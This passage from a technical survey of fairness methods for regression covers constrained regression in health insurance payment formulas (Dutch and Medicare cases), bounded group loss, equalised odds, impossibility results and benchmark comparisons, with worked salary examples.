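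| Mean residual difference penalty | 12.8% | −1,208 | +188 | 1,396 |
| Weighted average constraint ($\alpha=0.2$) | 12.6% | −411 | +62 | 473 |
| Net compensation penalty | 12.5% | −232 | +34 | 266 |
| Covariance constraint | 12.4% | −46 | +4 | 50 |
| Average constraint | 12.4% | −46 | +4 | 50 |

The average and covariance constraints remove 98% of the underpayment and reduce $R^2$ by half a percentage point. The remaining 46 dollars are an out-of-sample error, since the constraint holds exactly only on the data used for fitting.

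Zink and Rose tried four limits for the covariance, from 20% to 80% of its value under ordinary least squares, and all four gave the same result. This is probably because the published formula doesn't divide by the sample size. It applies a limit meant for an average to a sum over everyone in the sample, so even the loosest limit forces the covariance almost to zero.

A small fall in $R^2$, such as half a percentage point, is weak evidence that a constraint is harmless. *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* (van de Ven and van Kleef, 2024) argues that $R^2$ is a poor guide to insurers' incentives. Much medical spending is unpredictable, so insurers cannot exploit it, yet it dominates the measure. Because $R^2$ uses squared errors, a single loss of a million euros counts as much as a million losses of 1,000 euros. In one Dutch data set, adding socioeconomic indicators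 to the formula removed the predictable profits and losses on socioeconomic groups but raised $R^2$ only from 0.3438 to 0.3440. The paper recommends looking at the over- and underpayment of each group that insurers might target.

In the mental health data, the formula's diagnosis groups identify a mental health or substance use disorder in only 2.6% of the sample, about a fifth of the people who have one. Most of the extra money has to reach the group through these few people. If all of it did, their payments would have to rise by roughly 10,000 dollars each. Zink and Rose report that the coefficient for schizophrenia had the largest relative increase, 180%. Insurers would then probably profit from members with schizophrenia and still lose money on members whose disorders the formula does not identify, even though the payment is right for the group on average.

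Equality constraints can be fitted to large datasets without a slow general-purpose solver, because they have the closed form above. The solver that Zink and Rose used took 7 hours for 100,000 people and 3 days for a million. Van Kleef and colleagues fitted an equality-constrained regression to 16.5 million people with a standard option in the statistical software SAS.

### Why the penalties did worse

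Zink and Rose do not explain why the mean residual difference penalty closed only a third of the gap, but a short calculation does. Minimising $\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda D^2$ gives $w-\hat w=\lambda D\,(X^\top X)^{-1}c$. Putting this back into $D=D_0-c^\top(w-\hat w)$ gives

$$D=\frac{D_0}{1+\lambda k}.$$

The difference shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. At $\lambda=30{,}000$, the best value that Zink and Rose tried, it fell from 2,165 to 1,396, which implies that $k$ is about 0.000018. Reducing the difference by 90% would take a $\lambda$ of about half a million, and reducing it by 99% would take about 5 million. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalty gives practically the same fit as the covariance constraint, so it performed poorly because the values tried were too small.

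The choice of $\lambda$ depends more on the sample size than on the scale of the outcomes, although Zink and Rose expected $\lambda$ to be on that scale. The sum of squared errors grows with every person added, while the penalty remains a single squared average, so $\lambda$ must be ten times as large in a sample ten times as large to have the same effect.

The net compensation penalty can instead overpay the group. Because the penalty is linear, equal increases in $\lambda$ reduce the group's average residual by equal amounts, even past zero. The underpayment fell from 1,872 dollars to 232 dollars at $\lambda=10{,}000$. At that rate, it would disappear at about $\lambda=11{,}400$, and the group would be overpaid by about 1,400 dollars at $\lambda=20{,}000$ and 3,000 dollars at $\lambda=30{,}000$. Zink and Rose did find large overpayments at both of these last two values.

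The added squared error grows with the square of $\lambda$, so a 3% relative loss of $R^2$ at 10,000 should grow to about 12% and 28% at the larger values. Zink and Rose report 12% and 29%. (They print the $R^2$ at 20,000 as 11.9%, but a 12% decline from 12.9% gives 11.4%.) An analyst can avoid this sensitivity to $\lambda$ by setting a limit on the underpayment in dollars, which Zink and Rose describe as an alternative form of the method.

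### When the model is wrong

The average and covariance constraints, the best methods on the insurance data, often performed poorly in simulations. Zink and Rose generated a population of 100,000 with two outcomes and two overlapping protected groups, then drew 500 samples of 1,000 people and another 500 of 10,000. They fitted misspecified models, some omitting relevant variables and others including irrelevant ones. In the main comparison, the net compensation penalty improved fairness while losing 10% or less of $R^2$, but neither the average nor the covariance constraint did.

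The formula for the added error suggests why. Omitting variables can make the initial difference $D_0$ larger and can also leave features that identify the group poorly, as in the hobby example. Both increase the error added by exact equality. As with mean parity, halving the gap adds only a quarter as much error as closing it. The penalty may have done better partly because it did not require closing the gap completely. The weighted average constraint also allows a gap to remain, and the analyst can choose its size directly.

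### Errors that move to other groups

A constraint also creates payment errors for groups that the formula previously paid for correctly. Van Kleef and colleagues measured this with data on nearly the whole Dutch population. Eliminating the underpayment for users of home care reduced $R^2$ only from 22.5% to 22.2%. But home care users often have serious hospital diagnoses, so the constraint moved money to them by raising the payments for those diagnoses. Ordinary least squares pays the right average amount for each diagnosis group, but the constrained formula overpaid some of these groups by up to 1,280 euros per person and underpaid the 91% of people without such a diagnosis by up to 40 euros.

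To weigh these effects against each other, van Kleef and colleagues divided the population into 64 groups by home care, physiotherapy and diagnosis, and computed

$$\mathcal L=\sum_g s_g\,|\bar r_g-\bar c_g|^q .$$

Here $s_g$ is a group's share of the population, $\bar r_g$ is its average payment and $\bar c_g$ is its average cost. The exponent $q$ sets how much more a large error counts than a small one. With $q=2$, the total was lowest when the constraint removed 80% of the underpayment for home care. Removing more created new errors that outweighed the improvement. With $q=1$, the total was also lowest when the constraint removed only part of the underpayment.

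Some side effects were beneficial. In a health survey of 14,310 people, 19% rated their health as moderate or worse, and the original formula underpaid insurers for them by an average of 331 euros. The home care constraint reduced this underpayment to 118 euros, and a similar constraint for physiotherapy reduced it to 8 euros, although neither constraint used the survey data. Zink and Rose found less of this benefit in their simulations, where improving the results for one group generally neither helped nor harmed the other.

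A constraint needs only a group's average cost and average features, not a record of who belongs to it. A payer can therefore estimate both averages from a survey and still apply the formula to everybody, whereas using survey answers as inputs would require asking the entire population every year. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* uses constraints in this way.

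### The Dutch payment formula

The Netherlands has used such a constraint since 2024 in its payment formula for physical health care. *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression* (van Kleef, van Vliet and Panturu, 2024) reports that the previous formula overpaid for healthy people on average and underpaid for the chronically ill. The constraint requires average payments to equal average costs both for people whose spending on outpatient drugs was in the top quarter in at least one of the previous three years and for everyone else. In 2022 and 2023, the formula used this grouping as an ordinary input.

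Before the change, the researchers had tested eight versions of the constraint for the health ministry. All of them moved a substantial amount of money from healthy people to the chronically ill. Researchers had observed for years that the formula tended to leave insurers with more expensive members worse off. With the drug-spending versions, this tendency was no longer statistically significant.

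The follow-up study tested whether extra constraints could repair the side effects. Requiring correct average payments for three age groups removed their over- and underpayment, but it made the formula rely more on past drug use and past costs to satisfy the original constraint. That weakened insurers' incentives to control prices and volumes. The study also compared other definitions of chronic illness. The best one, drug spending in the top 30% in all three previous years, did at least as well as the existing constraint on every criterion. However, the researchers advised the government to weigh the gain against the uncertainty that another change would cause for insurers.

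Van Kleef and colleagues find that the 2026 system compensates for most predictable differences in cost but still compensates too little for groups defined by mental health. If better inputs do not solve this, they suggest considering constrained regression, or targeted payments made after the costs are known. In Directie Zorgverzekeringen's *Risicovereveningsmodel 2027* (2026), the government plans to revise the drug and diagnosis groups for 2027 but proposes no change to the constraint.

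The Netherlands is also the only national precedent that Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) cite in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*. US Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, still uses least squares to set payments to private plans.

### Capping each group's error

Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues studied alongside demographic parity, is another requirement on errors. It asks for the most accurate predictor whose average loss stays below a cap $\zeta$ in every group. For squared error, this means

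$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2\mid S=s]\le\zeta\ \text{ for every group } s.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier for each group, the problem becomes ordinary regression with extra weight on the groups that exceed the cap. The cap does not require making one group's predictions worse just to match another's.

In the hobby example, ignoring noise, the best unaware predictor has a mean squared error of 110 in group A and 56 in group B. Suppose the employer caps each group's error at 85. Giving squared errors in group A one and a half times the weight is enough to meet the cap. The error becomes 84 in group A and 78 in group B, and the overall error rises only from 78 to 80, whereas equalising the mean residuals added 216 to it.

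The cap on mean squared error leaves the mean residual difference at about −15, because squared error is the same whether a prediction is too high or too low by a given amount. If the employer instead predicts 40 for everyone in group A and 60 for everyone in group B, both mean residuals are zero, but group B's mean squared error is 133, well above the cap.

For insurance payments, the direction of the error matters, but a cap on squared error does little to control it. In the Medicare data of Reitsma and colleagues, annual spending has a standard deviation of 18,581 dollars and the formula explains about an eighth of the variance, so the mean squared error is about 300 million. Underpaying a group by 1,000 dollars per person adds only one million to that group's mean squared error, but it gives insurers a strong reason to avoid the group. A cap is more suitable where large errors in either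 direction cause harm, as with medical doses. A cap can also be impossible to meet, because no predictor can bring a group's error below the noise in its outcomes.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose discrimination lowers every recorded outcome in group A by $b$. If the mean residual difference is $D$ when measured against the recorded outcomes, it is $D+b$ when measured against the unbiased ones. A constraint that sets $D$ to zero therefore leaves a difference of $b$, the full amount of the bias.

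If merit has the same distribution in both groups and the market underpays group A, the regression function reproduces this bias in its salary predictions, even though its mean residual difference is zero. The barycenter predictor removes the bias but has a mean residual difference of −20. An auditor who checks only the mean residuals would therefore approve the biased predictor and reject the corrected one.

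Medicare is a real example of the problem. Reitsma and colleagues used diagnoses from 2018 to predict 2019 spending for 4,398,035 people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service. They approximated the formula that sets payments to Medicare Advantage, the programme's private plans. According to *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025), a policy brief on the study, these plans account for more than 450 billion dollars a year.

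| Group (Medicare's categories) | Average recorded spending (dollars) | Net compensation at baseline | Added payment under the disparities-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9,043 | −448 | 300 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | 5,868 | +1,513 | 604 |
| Black | 7,734 | +691 | 518 |
| Hispanic | 6,550 | +1,088 | 513 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 8,557 | −129 | – |

The formula already pays more for Asian, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries than their care costs. By the standard applied to mental health, these payments are too high, and an equal-residuals constraint would cut the average payment for a Black beneficiary by several hundred dollars. But Reitsma and colleagues attribute these groups' low recorded spending largely to barriers to care. If so, the apparent overpayment partly reflects care that people needed and did not receive.

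They therefore constrained net compensation to equal a chosen target instead of zero. For one set of targets, they fitted a regression to non-Hispanic White beneficiaries only and used it to estimate what the other groups would spend with the same access to care. The last column of the table shows the resulting increases. A simpler set added 417 dollars, or 5% of average spending, for each of the four minority groups, which matches the bonus Medicare pays to highly rated plans.

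Reitsma and colleagues reached these targets in two ways, both without changing total spending. Constrained regression changed the payments for diagnoses. Post-processing kept the original formula but added a fixed amount for each member of a minority group and subtracted a fixed amount for each non-Hispanic White beneficiary. For the disparities-based targets, the subtraction was about 68 dollars.

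Neither method had much effect on fit. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variance in spending, constrained regression with the disparities-based targets 12.6%, and post-processing 12.7%. This is as expected, because changes of a few hundred dollars are small compared with the variation in individual spending. By a rough calculation from the published figures, post-processing lowers the variance explained by about 0.05 percentage points. The result shows that a payer can adopt the targets with little loss of fit, but not that the targets are the right ones.

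The methods differed more in who gained. Post-processing gives every member of a minority group the same increase, regardless of health or location. Constrained regression raised payments for conditions that are more common in the minority groups, which also benefits White patients with those conditions. Compared with post-processing, it generally directed more money to people in poorer and otherwise disadvantaged counties, whatever their race or ethnicity. Reitsma and colleagues consider this wider reach desirable. Constrained regression also needs race data only to fit the formula, not to calculate each payment. Its drawback, as in the mental health data, is that a healthy Black beneficiary with no recorded condition may bring the insurer no extra money.

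A nonzero target corrects for biased outcomes only as far as someone can estimate the bias. The regression on White beneficiaries compares people with the same number of diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more illness in minority groups, people in those groups look healthier than they are and the target is too low, as Reitsma and colleagues acknowledge. The regression also compares people within the same county, so it does not correct for living in a county where everyone has poor access to care. Finally, it assumes that White patients' spending is the right standard, although some of that spending may be unnecessary.

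Higher payments also may not reach patients. An insurer that receives 518 dollars more for a Black member can keep the money as profit. Reitsma and colleagues did not model how insurers would respond, and they call for further policies to make sure insurers spend the extra payments on addressing the causes of the disparities.

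## How the methods compare with fairness methods for classification

For yes/no predictions, mean parity and demographic parity are the same requirement, because both require only that each group have the same share of members who get a yes. For numerical predictions they differ, and the difference affects decisions based on those predictions.

### Decisions at a cut-off

Suppose the employer shortlists everyone with a predicted salary of at least 55 for a senior post.

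| Predicted salaries | Shortlisted in group A | Shortlisted in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 62.5% |
| Means shifted to 52 | 35% | 42.5% |
| Barycenter | 40.6% | 40.6% |

With equal means, the remaining gap in pass rates depends on the cut-off. At 52 there is no gap, because half of each group passes. At 42 all of group A passes, but only three quarters of group B does. The barycenter salaries give equal pass rates at any cut-off.

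A classification method would normally correct the decisions at one cut-off. The employer could leave the predicted salaries unchanged and shortlist members of group A predicted to earn at least 41.9 and members of group B predicted to earn at least 63.75. This produces the same shortlist as applying a cut-off of 55 to the barycenter salaries. But the adjustments to the cut-off (13.1 down for A, 8.75 up for B) suit only a cut-off of 55. If the employer later lowers the cut-off to 45 and keeps the same adjustments, 91% of group A and 66% of group B pass.

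*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) points out that practitioners typically have to adjust the threshold when they deploy a model. It therefore measures unfairness by the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds, which for scores between 0 and 1 is the Wasserstein-1 distance. In the salary example, the average gap for thresholds between 30 and 80 is 40 percentage points originally, 10 after equalising the means and zero with the barycenter.

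Charpentier and colleagues consider full parity natural in classification but often too restrictive in regression, because an employer who always uses the same cut-off gains nothing from parity elsewhere on the scale.

### The best fair classifier is a fair regression with a cut-off

Now let $Y$ be 1 if a candidate is qualified and 0 otherwise, so that the regression function $f^*$ is the probability of being qualified. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose probability is at least 1/2. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove that the same rule works under demographic parity once the fair predictor replaces the probability. The most accurate aware classifier accepts a candidate exactly when

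$$g^*(x,s)\ge\tfrac12,$$

where $g^*$ is the barycenter predictor. They assume that the probabilities in each group are spread continuously over an interval. The result is not obvious, because $g^*$ minimises squared error, while a classifier's accuracy depends only on the number of wrong decisions.

A short argument shows why it holds. Parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group, and within a group it is best to accept the people with the highest probabilities. The only open choice is the rank $u$ above which to accept. Accepting a person with probability $q$, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected number of errors by $(1-q)-q=1-2q$. Lowering the bar slightly at rank $u$ admits people with probability $Q_A(u)$ from group A and $Q_B(u)$ from group B, in proportion to the groups' sizes. This reduces the number of errors as long as

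$$p_AQ_A(u)+p_BQ_B(u)>\tfrac12.$$

The left side is the fair prediction at rank $u$, so the bar should stop where the fair prediction equals 1/2.

The salaries, divided by 100, can be read as probabilities of being qualified. They are then uniform from 0.30 to 0.50 in group A and from 0.40 to 0.80 in group B. The uncorrected classifier accepts nobody in A and 75% of B. The fair probabilities run from 0.36 to 0.68, and a cut at 0.5 accepts 56.25% of each group. This is equivalent to applying thresholds of 0.3875 in group A and 0.575 in group B to the original probabilities. The average of the two thresholds, weighted by group share, is 0.5, and Gaucher and colleagues show that this always holds.

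The share of wrong decisions rises from 38.5% to 41.9%. In general, the increase is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f^*-\tfrac12|-\mathbb{E}\,|g^*-\tfrac12|,$$

and Gaucher and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the square root of the unfairness of $f^*$. That bound is 10.2 percentage points here, three times the actual 3.4, because a changed prediction matters to a classifier only if it crosses the threshold. If every probability were 0.2 higher, all candidates would pass 1/2, and parity would cost the classifier nothing. The fair regression would still add as much squared error as before.

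Jiang and colleagues had proposed "strong demographic parity" for classifiers, which requires the score behind the decisions to have the same distribution in every group. The theorem shows that the most accurate classifier with equal acceptance rates also meets this seemingly stricter requirement.

The link extends to other ways of scoring a classifier. If wrongly accepting someone costs $y$ and wrongly rejecting someone costs $1-y$, the cut-off moves from 1/2 to $y$, so a single fair regression provides the best fair classifier for every ratio of costs. For the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct acceptances divided by the number of qualified people plus the number of accepted people, the cut-off is the solution $\theta$ of

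$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1)\,\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g^*-\theta,\,0)\big].$$

In the example, $\theta$ is 0.34, which is below every fair probability, so the fair classifier with the best F1 score accepts everyone. An employer should therefore choose the performance measure as carefully as the fairness constraint.

### When the predictor cannot use the attribute

One might hope to rescue the theorem for unaware predictors by guessing each person's group from their features and applying the barycenter formula to the guess. Gaucher and colleagues note that the result does not in general satisfy parity. With two groups, the best unaware classifier at cut-off $y$ instead accepts a person when

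$$\eta(x)\ge y+\kappa(y)\,\Delta(x).$$

As before, $\eta(x)$ is the best prediction without $S$, and $\Delta(x)$ measures how strongly the features indicate group A. $\kappa(y)$ is the value that makes the acceptance rates equal at that cut-off.

Divol and Gaucher asked whether all of these classifiers, one for each cut-off, can be obtained by cutting a single fair regression. They can under a condition the paper calls nestedness, which requires that anyone who fails at one cut-off also fails at every higher one. The best fair unaware prediction for a person is then the highest cut-off at which they still pass, and cutting these predictions at any $y$ gives the best fair classifier for $y$. If the condition does not hold, cutting the regression gives a worse classifier than the best fair one for at least one cut-off. Aware predictors always satisfy the condition.

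The experience example, in which pay depends only on experience and group A has less of it, is nested. At a cut-off of 55, the best unaware rule shortlists people with expected salaries from 34.7 to 40, from 49.2 to 50, and above 68.5. This rule selects 30.6% of each group and produces the same shortlist as applying the cut-off to the unaware fair salaries, so the link between regression and classification holds even though the rule is absurd.

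Nestedness can also fail. One of Divol and Gaucher's examples, restated in salaries, concerns the surplus of each group over the other, meaning the people whose features are more common in their own group:

| | Features point strongly to the group | Features point half as strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's surplus | Half of it, expected salaries 60–65 | Half of it, 55–60 |
| Group B's surplus | Half of it, 60–65 | Half of it, 30–35 |

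At a cut-off of 60, half of each group's surplus passes, so no correction is needed. At 45, all of group A's surplus would pass but only half of group B's. Rejecting the people at 60–65 whose features strongly indicate group A closes this gap with the fewest rejections. These people then pass at a cut-off of 60 but fail at 45. No single score can produce both decisions, because anyone who scores at least 60 also scores at least 45.

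An employer with one permanent cut-off should then fit a classifier for that cut-off directly. Applying the cut-off to the unaware fair regression's predictions still gives equal acceptance rates, but with more errors than necessary.

### Counterparts

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) reviews three standard families of group criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency. Each has a version for yes/no predictions and a version for numerical predictions. In the table, the true-positive rate is the share of qualified people who get a yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people who get a yes.

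| | Yes/no predictions | Numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correction when $S$ is an input | A separate threshold for each group | Rank matching |
| Independence: predictions do not depend on the group | Equal acceptance rates | Equal distributions; equal means are a weaker version |
| Separation: predictions do not depend on the group among people with the same outcome | Equalised odds, meaning equal true-positive and false-positive rates | The same distribution of predictions at every value of the outcome |
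| Sufficiency: outcomes do not depend on the group among people with the same prediction | Calibration: of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified in each group | At each predicted value, the average outcome equals the prediction in each group; equal mean residuals are a much weaker version |

The last pairing is the loosest. A calibrated predictor has a mean residual of zero in every group, but a predictor with zero mean residuals can still be far from calibrated. For example, if we reversed all the predictions in group B, so that people at 40 received 80 and vice versa, the group's mean residual would still be zero.

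Residuals also behave differently in binary classification, where $Y-\hat Y$ is 1 for a qualified person who gets a no, −1 for an unqualified person who gets a yes, and 0 for a correct decision. A group's mean residual is therefore its share of false negatives minus its share of false positives. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a group with 30% of each has a mean residual of zero, the same as a group with no errors.

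Applying a cutoff to a score can create a difference in mean residuals that the score did not have. The probabilities in the example are right on average in both groups. The uncorrected classifier rejects all of group A, 40% of whom are qualified, so A's mean residual is 0.40. It accepts 75% of group B, 60% of whom are qualified, so B's is −0.15, and the difference is 0.55. After the correction for parity, the mean residuals are −0.16 for A and 0.04 for B, a difference of −0.20. Audits of a payment formula and of the decisions based on it can give opposite results about which group the errors favour.

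### Equalised odds with a continuous target

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised odds (also called equality of odds) in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and defined it for outcomes of any type. This criterion allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as the outcomes do.

Even the regression function usually violates it. Suppose that actual salaries are spread evenly within 5 of the expected ones, and consider everyone who earns 52. Those in group A have expected salaries between 47 and 50, because nobody in A has an expected salary above 50. Those in group B have expected salaries between 47 and 57. The average prediction for people who earn 52 is therefore 48.5 in group A and 52 in group B.

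With a yes/no outcome and a yes/no prediction, equalised odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups. Randomly changing some of a classifier's decisions can make it meet this requirement. With a continuous outcome such as salary, the whole distribution of predictions must match across groups at every possible salary. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, show that this is often impossible for a deterministic predictor, even with unlimited data. In their simplest case, a feature and an outcome both depend linearly on the protected attribute, each with its own noise. Unless both noise terms are normally distributed, no linear predictor that uses the feature satisfies equalised odds.

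The normal distribution is an exception because covariances then determine all dependence. If the prediction, outcome and attribute are jointly normal, equalised odds reduces to one equation,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,S)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(f,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S).$$

This constraint is linear in the model's coefficients, so a single Lagrange multiplier can enforce it, as with mean parity. Del Barrio and colleagues derive the best predictor under equalised odds for a linear model of this kind. With other distributions, predictions can satisfy the constraint and still depend on the group in other ways.

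Tang and Zhang's own solution is to let the predictor be random. They prove that, under mild conditions, a random predictor can satisfy equalised odds and still depend on the features or the attribute. That is a weak guarantee, because the dependence may be too slight to be useful. To find a good predictor, they give a neural network random noise as an extra input and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big(f(X,S,E),Y\big)\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{dependence}(f,S\mid Y).$$

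Here $E$ is the noise, and the second term is a kernel measure of how much the predictions depend on the group among people with the same outcome. HSIC is the corresponding measure for parity. As with any randomised predictor, identical candidates can receive different salaries.

*FairReweighing* (2025) instead reweights the training examples before an ordinary regression, using estimated densities that measure how common each combination of attribute and outcome is. Such weights are meant to weaken the relationship between group and outcome in the training data by counting rare combinations, such as high earners in the lower-paid group, more heavily. The approach also handles continuous attributes, such as age, but does not guarantee exact equality.

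The result is also hard to check, because the usual measures for continuous outcomes rely on additional fitted models to approximate the densities. *Comparative Separation* (2026) warns that errors in these models can bias the assessment, and describes a method that avoids densities by comparing pairs of people. The method records which member of each pair has the higher outcome and checks whether the predictions order such pairs equally well across groups.

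Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues handle an intermediate case, in which the outcome is yes/no but the score is continuous and equalised odds should hold at every threshold. They move each score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its barycenter value and choose the $\lambda$ that minimises the average gap in true-positive and false-positive rates. This gap is convex in $\lambda$, so the search is easy, but adjusting one parameter usually cannot close the gaps completely. A score that predicts outcomes almost perfectly needs hardly any correction because it already nearly satisfies equalised odds. The probabilities in the example are poor predictors within each group, and their best $\lambda$ is close to 1.

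Post-processing a good model is enough under demographic parity, but not always for classifiers under equalised odds. Tang and Zhang prove that training a classifier with the equalised-odds constraint is never worse than correcting the finished classifier, and it can be better because the features contain information that the classifier's decisions have discarded.

### Impossibility results

In 2017 Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that risk scores cannot satisfy several attractive criteria at once. Chouldechova's result concerns yes/no decisions. Write $b$ for the share of a group that is qualified, and PPV for the share of accepted people who are qualified. Counting the accepted people in two ways gives

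$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

Suppose that 40% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified. If a classifier has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 75% and a true-positive rate of 60% in both groups, its false-positive rate must be 13% in group A and 30% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns scores. They require calibration within each group and "balance", meaning that qualified people have the same average score $m_1$ in both groups, and unqualified people the same average score $m_0$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, so

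$$b=b\,m_1+(1-b)\,m_0$$

must hold for both groups. Two different values of $b$ can satisfy this only if $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$, which means perfect prediction. The probabilities in the example are calibrated but far from balanced. Qualified people average 0.41 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and unqualified people average 0.39 and 0.57.

Better data can reduce the conflict between calibration and equalised odds in classification, and perfect prediction removes it. In regression, mean parity and equal mean residuals conflict even under perfect prediction, because a perfect predictor reproduces the full gap in average outcomes between groups. Better data therefore cannot resolve the conflict, and an employer has to decide whether predictions should reproduce the gap.

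Equalised odds conflicts with both of these requirements for classifiers. If it holds, the gap in acceptance rates is

$$(b_A-b_B)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, meaning that qualified people have the same chance of a yes in both groups, and so do unqualified people. If the groups' shares of qualified people, $b_A$ and $b_B$, differ, demographic parity requires both groups to have the same rate of yes decisions, which is possible only if qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of a yes. Equal mean residuals require the difference between the groups' rates to be $b_A-b_B$, which is possible only if every decision is correct.

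Numerical predictions can avoid both conflicts because, unlike yes-or-no predictions, they can be rescaled. Suppose a predictor satisfies equalised odds, and its predictions average $26+0.5y$ among people who earn $y$. Doubling every prediction's distance from 52 makes the average exactly $y$. Equalised odds still holds and the mean residual becomes zero in both groups, but the predictor's random errors also double.

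Parity and equalised odds can also coexist when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose the groups have the same share of people earning over 60 but differ in pay below that. A predictor that reflects only whether someone earns over 60 satisfies both requirements and still gives information about pay. Del Barrio and colleagues state that the two are incompatible for outcomes in general, but this example shows that they need not be beyond yes/no outcomes.

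Even when fairness criteria unavoidably conflict, the size of the conflict can vary. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) considers classifiers for which the share of qualified people among those given a yes is the same in every group, as is the share among those given a no. These classifiers depart from equalised odds by different amounts, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding the one that departs least. In practice, that classifier was often nearly as accurate as the most accurate classifier of this kind.

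## Benchmarks and what the methods scored on them

Researchers have tested methods for demographic parity on a few data sets, and have used two of them, Communities and Crime and Law School, repeatedly.

| Data set | Records | Number to predict | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 residents, scaled to 0–1 | Share of Black residents, high or low |
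| Law School | 20,649 US law students | Grade average, scaled to 0–1 | White or non-white |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY) | Not reported | Grade average, scaled to 0–1 | Race |
| Student Performance | 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools | Final grade | Gender |
| University of Genoa | 5,000 students who enrolled in 2017–18 | Average grade after one semester | Gender |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | 207,019 adults in California, 2018 | Logarithm of income | Race |

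The first five come from Chzhen and colleagues. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a community, not a person. The researchers divided the communities by their share of Black residents into a group of 970 with an average crime score of 0.35 and a group of 1,024 with an average of 0.13. For the NLSY, a long-running survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, they imagined a company that has to predict job candidates' academic scores because it cannot see them. The Genoa data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the test.

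The ACS is much larger and more recent. The Folktables software package has made it easy to use since 2021, but the package's standard tasks are yes/no predictions, such as whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Wang and colleagues turned this into a regression problem by predicting income itself.

### The 2020 comparison

Berk and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2017, computing a "price of fairness" on six data sets. This is the lowest error a model can achieve while keeping unfairness within a chosen fraction of ordinary regression's, divided by the error of ordinary regression. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more error. They measured unfairness with their own penalties on pairs of people, whereas later tests mostly use the KS distance.

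Chzhen and colleagues ran the comparison that later researchers have built on. They split each data set at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, did this 30 times, and averaged the results. To choose a model's settings, they used cross-validation to find every setting with an error within 10% of the best, then took the one with the lowest KS distance.

They applied the barycenter correction to linear regression, kernel regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They compared the corrected forests with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction and with Raff and colleagues' "fair forests", which take the sensitive attribute into account while growing each tree. Each cell below gives the mean squared error, followed by the KS distance.

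| Random forest | Communities and Crime | Law School | NLSY | Student Performance | Genoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.055 / 0.55 | 3.59 / 0.45 | 1.31 / 0.10 |
| Fair forests | 0.030 / 0.21 | 0.058 / 0.06 | 0.066 / 0.08 | 4.28 / 0.09 | 1.38 / 0.02 |
| Reduction | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 1.40 / 0.02 |
| Barycenter | 0.033 / 0.08 | 0.064 / 0.02 | 0.070 / 0.03 | 4.18 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

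The barycenter has the lowest KS distance on every data set. Its error is about 12% higher than the reduction's on average, and its KS distance is about 53% lower. Its error is 14% to 65% higher than the uncorrected forest's.

The increase of 0.013 on Communities and Crime is close to what the theory predicts. The two groups are almost equally large and their averages differ by 0.22, so just removing that difference must add about $0.25\times 0.22^2=0.012$ to the squared error of the regression function. If the forest is close to the best possible predictor, no method could have reached parity here with a much smaller increase.

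With linear regression on the NLSY, the contrast between the methods is sharper:

| Linear regression, NLSY | Error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.73 |
| Constraint of Oneto and colleagues | 0.156 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of Berk and colleagues | 0.189 | 0.49 |
| Barycenter | 0.203 | 0.09 |

The barycenter method's error is 30% higher than that of Oneto and colleagues' method, which constrains the model during fitting, but its KS distance is 82% lower. Chzhen and colleagues conclude from such figures that accuracy worsens much less, in relative terms, than fairness improves. They put the loss of accuracy at 1% to 30% compared with the most accurate fairness method, although the smallest loss in their table is about 8%.

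As one NeurIPS reviewer of Chzhen and colleagues objected, percentages of error and percentages of KS distance have no common unit, so comparing them does not show that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a good one. The reviewer wrote that parity always reduces accuracy, and that the important question is whether any other method achieves the same fairness with less error. A second reviewer pointed out that the paper shows one point per method, while methods such as that of Berk and colleagues can produce a curve of compromises, some of which might be better on both error and fairness. The meta-review asked for a discussion of the missing curve, but the published experiments section does not include one.

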